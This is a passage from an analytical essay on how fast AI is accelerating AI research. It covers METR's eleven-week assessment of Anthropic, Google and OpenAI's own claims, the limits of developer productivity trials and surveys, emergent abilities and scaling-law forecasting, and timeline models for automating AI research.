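OpenAI's researchers believe agents are meaningfully speeding up their work. But the September report gives no overall acceleration factor (the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate in an earlier period), and it warns that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as the individual measures.

### Google DeepMind and the steady trend

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), a safety report on the company's new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It said that some of the work was becoming automated but people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a person had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that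 trend, which Google put down to more computing power and organisational investment.

Seven weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a rather different impression in a Financial Times interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal (2026) adds in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that AI systems help researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs by itself.

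That is a much looser use of "recursive self-improvement" than AISI's, which requires research without human intervention. The interview also concerns a different measure, how often a company releases models, which can increase without the models improving faster. And AI can contribute a lot without any acceleration. Suppose improvements became 1.5 times as hard to find this year, while AI made researchers 1.5 times as productive. The index would rise at its old rate and Google would find no acceleration, but progress would have slowed by a third without AI.

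This would make both accounts true, but Google has published too little to show whether it happened. The October report is the more careful account. Kavukcuoglu also had an obvious interest in presenting Google as a leader among the companies competing with OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) measures the speedup by how many lines of code the company's engineers merge into its software per day. This number stayed roughly constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

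Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much a researcher's total output grows when they produce eight times as much code. Assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before, Kwa found that output more than doubles under every standard economic model, though others at METR disagree.

A simple model shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose that code accounts for a third of research output, so that

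output = code^(1/3) × other work^(2/3).

Eight times as much code then doubles output. But the newer code may take twice as many lines to do the same job, even if Claude writes it well. In that case, the useful amount of code has grown only fourfold, and output rises by a factor of about 1.6.

The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said that AI was making the company's research as a whole significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that sounded less certain. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also said the true factor could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than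 two". That seems right, because the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03.

The wording mattered because the speed of research bears on Anthropic's safety commitments. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold for automated research.

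### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The review came out of the most detailed outside study yet of how AI affects an AI company's research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data, including figures on benchmark scores, training computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, and held about fifteen interviews with its employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

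In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. If scores rose by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year after it, for example, the acceleration factor would be 1.9.

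| Analysis | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across alternative ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

A factor of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as it would have made in nearly two years at the old rate. The interval shows how far the estimate might be off if METR's main method is right. The wider range shows how much the estimate depends on the method, and its lower end implies hardly any acceleration.

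The data also include models that Anthropic has not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including them raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. From the public models alone, a reader could conclude that there was a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and no change in the rate before or after. The unreleased models make that conclusion much harder to defend, but outsiders can't test them.

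METR offers two possible reasons why the factor falls to 1.4 when the data cover all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would distort its trend. Or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's scores could better reflect real ability.

The index's scale is also a problem, because a one-point gain does not represent a fixed amount of progress, and neither does a doubling of the time horizon. If the harder benchmarks happen to spread strong models further apart, scores will seem to accelerate even when the underlying ability grows steadily. The factor is therefore much better evidence that something changed after October 2025 than that progress exactly doubled.

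### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

A company can also speed up by buying GPUs, hiring people or finding a good new method. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an earlier acceleration in several measures that seemed to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. That looks like the effect of a new training method, as agents did little research at the time.

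METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of Anthropic's current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and stresses that this is uncertain. It thinks that other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If the overall factor is 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind that guess. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose that they rested on redacted material. Mowshowitz notes that the redacted parts include an analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR reported that it saw no strong bottleneck ahead,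 but the public can see little of the support for that finding.

The hidden evidence may not be decisive either. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. But according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so it is hard to attribute the finding to their expectations. Several forecasters brought their dates forward after the report came out. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal reading of the report, thinks Anthropic has already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

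### Why people misjudge how much AI helps them

Researchers can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work, so simply asking them is unreliable. In a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them faster. The slowdown is out of date, since the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. The misjudgement is more worrying, because the developers were experts judging their own daily work. One plausible reason for it is that working with AI takes less effort, which is easy to mistake for taking less time.

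Poor code may have added to the mistake. METR (2025) had an agent attempt some of the same tasks by itself, and the agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review. A developer who sees the tests pass may think the job is nearly done when most of the tidying up remains.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. By February 2026, it no longer trusted the results, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to do any work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who signed up. Some developers also ran several agents at once, so it was hard to measure how long each task took.

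The refusals probably make AI look less useful than it is. Suppose AI halves the working time of half the developers and does nothing for the rest, an average saving of 25%. If everyone in the first group refuses to work without AI, the trial will include only developers who gain nothing and will find no benefit. METR's two trials therefore don't give a usable trend from 2025 to 2026.

Surveys avoid that problem but again rely on unreliable self-assessments. A LessWrong post by wunan quotes figures from an Anthropic model's system card, in which heavy users reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean of more than 3 times. For the mean to be that far above the median, a few people must have reported very large gains. In the post's discussion, someone flatly refuses to believe the numbers because of METR's first trial.

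METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and criticised the staff survey behind it for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because it is known to be difficult to get accurate answers to such questions. It concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk. METR also noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, so most readers could not have judged the risk for themselves. It thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially well before full automation.

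Even accurate answers could mislead. Suppose an agent spends ten minutes making twenty graphs that would have taken a researcher a whole day. Asked how much longer the work would have taken without AI, the researcher can truthfully say about fifty times as long. But without AI the researcher would have made only two of the graphs, because the other eighteen weren't worth the time.

METR (2026) tried to improve on this with its own survey in spring 2026. It asked technical workers how much more value they produced because of AI, rather than only how much time they saved, and what payment they would accept to give up the tools for a while. Asking about value at least gives less weight to unneeded work like the eighteen graphs. However, the payment was hypothetical, and people may be no better at estimating the value of their work than the time they save.

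The main advantage of the 1.9 estimate for Anthropic over these surveys is that it does not depend on people's impressions of their own speed. METR's guess that AI causes 80% of the acceleration is more vulnerable to errors in such impressions, because part of the evidence came from interviews with staff.

### Fast progress and weak open-ended research

Anthropic may be improving its models about twice as fast as before, with most of the gain coming from AI. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues and Epoch AI tested could not produce a good research paper or match a known training method. These findings are compatible because AI can speed up a company's research even if it can't run a whole project.

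A company needs to speed up only about 46% of its work tenfold to go 1.7 times as fast overall, according to Amdahl's law. This is a crude model of a whole company's progress, but coding, debugging and watching training runs could plausibly make up that share of the work. People would still choose the questions, design the important experiments and decide what to believe. At OpenAI they also step in when an agent goes wrong, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations had almost no human help and kept following their own bad decisions.

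METR's conclusion covers well-specified tasks, and capability indexes are built largely from benchmarks with definite answers. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing narrow capabilities, which help AI to optimise AI, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Models could keep getting better at speeding up training code, and so help to build their successors, without becoming much better at deciding what to study.

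How long the acceleration can continue then depends on which tasks agents take over next. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how better AI technology both lets a given amount of computing power do more research and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The paper treats research tasks as complements, so a shortage of one kind of work limits the benefit of more of another. It deliberately leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments.

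Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how different the two effects are:

| Share of work that agents speed up | Speed of agents on that work | Speed of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 10 times | 1.7 times |
| 46% | 100 times | 1.8 times |
| 66% | 10 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times |

Making agents ten times faster at the work they already do would barely speed up research. Extending them to another fifth of the work would help much more, but that fifth might require the research judgement that agents lacked in the open-ended tests. If agents don't acquire that judgement, the acceleration should level off as people become the bottleneck, but if they do, today's factor of about 2 is a poor basis for predicting later speedups.

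Outsiders could more easily track how much AI speeds up research if the companies published better data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. OpenAI's breakdown of agents' output by phase of research is a start, but agents could write many plans without any of them being good.

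## Do new capabilities arrive unpredictably?

If agents acquired research judgement, the acceleration factor could soon rise well above today's value of about 2, so companies would like to know in advance which model will have it. Before training starts, a company can quite accurately forecast a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts unseen text. The model's score on a given task, such as finding a bug in training code, is harder to forecast, and its usefulness in real work is harder still.

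### Why loss is predictable

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. If it assigns "chocolate" a probability of 25%, its loss on that token is −ln 0.25 ≈ 1.39. At 50%, the loss would be 0.69. The model's loss on a test text, also known as log-perplexity, is the average loss over all the tokens in the text.

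When researchers train a series of models in the same way, with more computing power each time, the loss falls along a regular curve called a scaling law. A simple version is

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*α*),

where *C* is the computing power used in training and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power, since no model can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate *E*, *A* and *α* from small models and then extend the curve to a large one. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) credits Kaplan and colleagues with showing in 2020 that similar laws hold for the size of the model and the amount of training data.

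Suppose the scaling exponent *α* is 0.05 and a small model's loss is 1.00 above the minimum. Each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies that excess by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, so it falls to 0.89, then 0.79, then 0.71. The gains shrink slightly each time, but they are easy to predict. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that scaling curves for loss span a more than ten-million-fold range.

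The law applies to one way of training, and changing the data or the model's design can shift the curve. It also doesn't predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do.

### The case for sudden gains

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic argued that a model's abilities can be surprising even when its loss is predictable. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples, which they called emergent abilities. They defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

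One example is a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. The smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, even though the computing used to train them varied by several orders of magnitude. The score jumped in the version with 13 billion parameters, which was trained with 2 × 10²² FLOPs (arithmetic operations). Scores for Google's LaMDA models also jumped, at about 10²³ FLOPs. Among the GPT-3 versions, only the largest, with 175 billion parameters, could add and subtract four- and five-digit numbers.

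Another example shows the risk of concluding that a type of model can't learn something. In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one worked example, and its developers suggested that the architecture might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general architecture and about eight times the computing power.

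Size was not the only factor, however. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM did better than chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA models more than twice its size did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may be one reason. So an ability doesn't appear at a fixed model size, and a better training method can produce it in a smaller model.

### Does the jump come from the measure?

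In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that emergent abilities might be a mirage created by the choice of measure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument that scores which give no credit for a nearly correct answer, such as exact match, rise sharply as models get larger, while the probability the model gives to each correct token rises smoothly over the same range of sizes.

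Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, all ten must be right, and errors are independent. The chance of a correct answer is then the accuracy per token raised to the tenth power:

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising accuracy per token from 50% to 70% is a big improvement, but it hardly affects the score. Going from 80% to 99% raises the score from 11% to 90%. Small tests exaggerate the effect further. A model with 50% accuracy per token gets about one answer in a thousand right, so on a test of 200 questions it would score zero about four times in five.

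Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. They found that on six of their emergent tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell even while the scores stayed near zero. They thought the explanation was incomplete, because scores also jumped on tasks where the model only had to choose a category. But scores on those tasks can hide gradual progress too. If a model picks the most likely of four options, the probability of the right one can rise from 10% to 30% without changing the score, as long as a wrong option stays at 35%.

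A better counterexample is a task that small models can't do at all. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the standard type of language model, can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers. Partial credit wouldn't remove that limit. The problem is artificial, though, and doesn't show how many ordinary abilities have such a threshold.

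The mirage argument also does not remove the practical problem, because many real tasks are all-or-nothing. One wrong line can stop a program from working, and one invalid step ruins a proof. When all ten tokens of an answer must be correct, raising per-token accuracy from 90% to 99% turns a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses whether an ability that jumps on a coarse measure but grows steadily on a finer one should still count as emergent. For forecasting, the label matters less than whether anyone could have found the finer measure before the jump. Finding one is easy for arithmetic, but there is no agreed list of the small steps a model must get right to design a sound experiment.

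### Jumps within a training run

Some jumps remain even with a smooth measure. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of small open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size, each from a different random starting point.

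In one task, the model had to continue a sequence it had already seen once. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied a lot between runs of the same size. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. The mirage argument doesn't explain this jump, because measuring probability should reveal gradual progress.

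Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out the earlier tokens that matter for its next prediction. They took the attention patterns of 16 of the model's components just after the jump and imposed them on a copy of the model saved just before it. The earlier copy could then do most of what the later one could, which suggests that the main obstacle had been learning which tokens to attend to.

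Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that, on many tasks, models of the same size either succeed reliably or fail completely, depending on the random starting point of training. Larger models succeed more often. If three runs in ten succeed at one size and six in ten at the next, the average score rises smoothly from 30% to 60%, although each run still either succeeds or fails. A company usually trains its largest model only once, so the average cannot tell it whether that model will succeed.

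A model's average loss can fall smoothly even if it learns each skill abruptly, provided it learns thousands of small skills at different times, because each skill affects only a few of the tokens in the average. The experiments used simple tasks and models thousands of times smaller than today's best, so they show how a jump can happen but not how often jumps happen in large models.

### Forecasting a task score

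Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by loss instead of size. Models with the same loss had similar abilities, and on some tasks scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold. A company that knows the threshold can use a scaling law to estimate when a model will cross it, but the threshold can be identified only after some model has crossed it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that loss corresponds to ability across different sizes and architectures, but only if the training data stay the same.

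Snell and colleagues (2024) tried to predict jumps in capability. They fine-tuned small models on the task, which made the jump appear at a smaller scale, and more fine-tuning data made it appear at an even smaller one. By extrapolating this trend back to a model with no fine-tuning, they could predict jumps in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

Ordinary extrapolation often fails. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites work by Lourie and colleagues in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. Some scores jumped, some got worse as models grew, and some got worse before they improved. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaced the fixed formula with a neural network that learns from the past scores and token-by-token losses of many open models. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped curve. Even with a small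 average error, predictions can be far off on a few tasks, which may be the ones that matter.

One recent method makes a test easier until even weak models can score on it. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) used three kinds of hint: showing the model the first part of a worked solution, showing it the whole solution with some words hidden, or letting a stronger model influence its choice of each token. Scores rose smoothly as the hints increased, even for models that scored near zero without them.

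A larger hint had much the same effect as a larger model. Apart from adjustments for the lowest and highest possible scores, the fitted law is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*aC* + *bH* + *c*))),

where *C* is the logarithm of the computing power, *H* is the size of the hint, and *a*, *b* and *c* are fitted constants. To forecast a large model's score on the original test, van Adrichem and colleagues fit the law to small models with hints, then set *H* to zero and *C* to the large model's value.

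They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, they forecast the score of a model trained with a thousand times as much. The forecast was within 3 points of the real score, 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to a tenth of the target model's computing power reduced that error by only one point. Across several families of models and harder tests, hints cut the typical error from 21 points to 4.3.

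The main comparison covered only cases where some models in a family scored zero on the original test and others scored above zero. The headline error therefore comes from cases where the researchers knew that scores rose above zero somewhere in the range of models. A company facing a new test would not know this. Two of the hinting methods also need worked solutions, which exist for school mathematics but not for most open research questions.

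### Gains outside the curve

A scaling law extrapolates from the results of one training method, so it can't predict the effect of a method that nobody has invented yet. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining.

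Such a method can also improve quickly for a while because companies start by using little computing on it. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's training computing, the company can do ten times as much by increasing the total by 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses half, another tenfold increase would make the total 5.5 times as large. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted on similar grounds that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figures for time horizons showed no slowdown.

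Companies don't all adopt a new method at the same time, so jumps in capability can come at different dates. After METR's report on Anthropic, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* pointed out that OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later, may have caused both accelerations. If so, AI's help with research would explain less of Anthropic's acceleration than METR guessed. There are too few public scores to tell whether this is right.

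Using more computing power to produce answers can raise scores without any change to the model. Epoch AI notes that models began to do this at about the same time as reinforcement learning expanded, so the two effects are hard to separate. Progress did not accelerate on one of the four measures it examined, which allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. Better scaffolds can also raise scores, as when AIDE² improved its research agent without retraining either language model.

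Pretraining also improves in ways that a single curve does not show. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using every combination of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of 12, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on different training data are not comparable. The proportions could be different for large models, which they did not test.

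### OpenAI's pretraining record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a rare record of its own models' loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that AI progress comes mainly from training better predictors of text, and that most other techniques harness the intelligence this produces. He wants AI companies to use loss as a shared measure in their safety standards.

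*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5. The models were tested on a fixed collection of OpenAI's own code that was kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model assigned to the right next token grew by about 2% a year before the break and by about 17% a year after it.

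This doesn't contradict scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power rather than date. If computing power had grown at a steady rate with the same training method, the formula would predict a slight slowdown. OpenAI must therefore have increased computing power much faster, found better methods, or both. Raschka would like to see the same graph plotted against computing power instead of dates, which would help separate these explanations.

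gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an undramatic account. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem in early 2026 and applied two years of ordinary research at once, along with the computing power it had accumulated. That would produce a steep fall in loss without any sudden increase in the rate of discovery. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, only that other explanations have to do better. It fits the flat early part of the record well. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training.

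The size of the break is also uncertain. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer divided the same code into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code equally well would have a loss per token about 11% higher. This could have hidden an improvement in 2024 and made the early trend look too flat. If the true early rate were 0.05 a year, the later rate would be only about three times as fast. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape may be a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI acknowledges the test collection is small.

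Other measures don't show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR offered the hypothesis on 5 December that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Capability indexes reflect these gains, while loss measures only next-token prediction. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve in response to OpenAI. Kaplan considers loss useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but says one drawback of using it as a safety limit is that it misses the effect of reinforcement learning.

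### The surge in mathematics

The clearest recent jump in results came in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (LessWrong, December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months. That is 16 times the previous record rate, which was four in a year. AI did more than find counterexamples, which made up a smaller share of its results than of human results over the past decade.

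A steady improvement could still have caused the surge. Suppose a system makes 200 independent attempts at a problem and a proof checker picks out any valid proof. If each attempt has a 0.01% chance of success, the system solves the problem about 2% of the time. At 0.1% per attempt this rises to 18%, and at 1% to 87%. Both steps are tenfold improvements in the success rate per attempt, but the second produces most of the increase in how often the system solves the problem.

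Famous open problems have also all resisted serious attempts to solve them. A small improvement that lifts a model past the level they require may therefore take it from solving none of them to solving many within months. Releasing results in batches can make the rise look even steeper, as when OpenAI released hundreds together in October. Someone tracking the chance of success per attempt might have predicted the surge, but the number of solved problems would have given little warning.

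Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a similar burst of discoveries in training algorithms could come as early as 2027. Such a burst would need many unsolved problems that are slightly too hard for current models, and ways to check the answers without much time or compute. Training algorithms only partly meet the second condition, because a result on a small model may not hold for a large one.

### Usefulness in real work

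Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had crossed "an invisible capability line" in November 2025. In his account, the models had improved only incrementally, but many harder coding problems suddenly seemed within reach. Epoch AI's capability index shows no unusual jump at that point. Its top score was 150.0 in August 2025, 153.1 in November, 155.1 in December and 158.6 the following March.

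The time needed to check an agent's work can produce a threshold like this. In the earlier example of an eight-hour task, delegation saves time only when more than 31% of the agent's results are sound. If the share rises from 28% to 34%, the expected time falls only from about 8.3 hours to 7.8, but that is enough to make delegation faster than doing the task oneself. Many researchers might start delegating within a few months of each other. An interview summary in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* gives a similar explanation, that reliability had crossed the threshold at which AI tools start to feel useful.

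Impressions of a sudden change are weak evidence that one occurred, and better benchmark scores don't always produce one. For September 2026, Naam's extrapolation from benchmarks gives an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for its own research. OpenAI's estimate also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted, although researchers may have been delegating harder tasks.

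### Where gains are smooth and where they jump

Part of the disagreement comes from how progress is scaled on a graph. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI has a fixed unit. Epoch's capability index looks like a fairly straight line, while METR's time horizons curve sharply upwards, but Lewis considers them essentially the same picture on different scales. If each extra hour of time horizon were an equal gain in ability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be bigger than all earlier progress in AI combined. The units of Epoch's index depend on an assumed curve that links ability to scores.

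Loss has this problem too, but its relation to computing power is the best-supported regularity in the field and has held over an enormous range, provided the training method stays the same. Loss is less regular over time, since a company can stall for years and then catch up. The evidence for OpenAI's sharp break comes from only 13 models from one company.

Scores on individual tasks sometimes jump. Schaeffer and colleagues explain many of these jumps but not all, and researchers can predict some of them with recent forecasting methods. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models and short questions with known answers, so it gives little guidance on when an agent will be able to run a research project.

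Usefulness seems the most likely to change abruptly, because people need complete results and stop checking everything only when errors are rare enough. The evidence for this is mostly arithmetic and anecdote. Research judgement may improve gradually, since models' agreement with experts about the quality of arguments has risen steadily for three years. But nobody has established how much of that skill an agent needs before a team can let it choose its own experiments.

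## Can anyone forecast when AI research will be automated?

If nobody knows how much research judgement agents need, or which model will first have it, it may be impossible to say when AI research will run without people. The argument from unpredictability has two premises:

1. Some important abilities appear in AI systems at times that nobody can predict.
2. AI systems need at least one such ability, perhaps research judgement, before they can do AI research without people.

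Therefore nobody can predict with confidence when they will do so.

The first premise is partly true, since a company can forecast its next model's loss far better than its usefulness. The second is less certain, because research judgement might improve gradually, in which case anyone with a good measure of it could track its progress. Nobody has such a measure yet, so the conclusion seems reasonable.

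Greater uncertainty about when AI research will be fully automated makes both very early and very late dates more likely, so it doesn't imply that the date is far off. Suppose two forecasters both take the start of 2031 as their central date, with normally distributed uncertainty, but one has a standard deviation of 1.5 years and the other 4 years. The first gives a 2% chance that full automation arrives before 2028 and a 2% chance that it arrives after 2033. The second gives each a 23% chance. Someone who expects a late date and then admits to being unsure should therefore worry more about 2027.

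A sceptic who concludes that AI research won't be automated soon needs a further assumption, for instance that research judgement requires a new discovery on the scale of reasoning models and that such discoveries are rare. Anyone who expects automation soon also has to assume that companies can achieve it by scaling up the methods they already have.

The shadow evaluations, in which agents worked on the questions of unpublished papers, offer a little support for the second addition. The agents' AI referee rejected every draft, as the human graders later did, but both papers deserved rejection, so a referee that rejected everything would have done just as well. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, companies could use their verdicts as a reward in reinforcement learning, and progress might be quick.

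### Extending a trend to a threshold

Most quantitative forecasts start with a steadily rising measure. The forecaster decides what level would amount to automation and extends the trend to that level. METR's time horizon was an obvious choice of measure. It stood at about 40 hours in November 2026 and was doubling every 3.6 months.

Nobody knows what horizon is long enough to automate AI research, or whether the doubling time will stay the same. This table shows how many months the trend would take to reach three possible thresholds. In the outer columns, each doubling takes 10% less or 10% more time than the one before.

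| Horizon required | Doublings speed up | Constant doubling time | Doublings slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month of work (160 hours) | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| A year of work (2,000 hours) | 16 | 20 | 26 |
| A century of work (200,000 hours) | 26 | 44 | 80 |

When the threshold is high, a small change in the trend moves the forecast date by years. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model originally relied on time horizons. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that one of the model's 33 inputs, whether doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder, could move the model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

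### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of what it calls an Automated Coder. At that point, the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026, the project acknowledged that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. It added two other ways to set the threshold, based on revenue and coding uplift.

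Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. A factor of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the project tracks the uplift minus 1 and assumes that this quantity doubles at regular intervals. If *u* is today's uplift, *U* the uplift of an Automated Coder and *d* the doubling time, the wait is

*d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)).

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, estimated an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. Those estimates put the date 21 months later, in May 2028. Raising the threshold to 32 adds less than four months. The date depends much more on today's uplift. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04, from METR's second developer trial, would move it to spring 2030. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4 in April. With that uplift and a doubling time of 3.6 months, which Kokotajlo also derived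 from their answers, the date would be June 2027.

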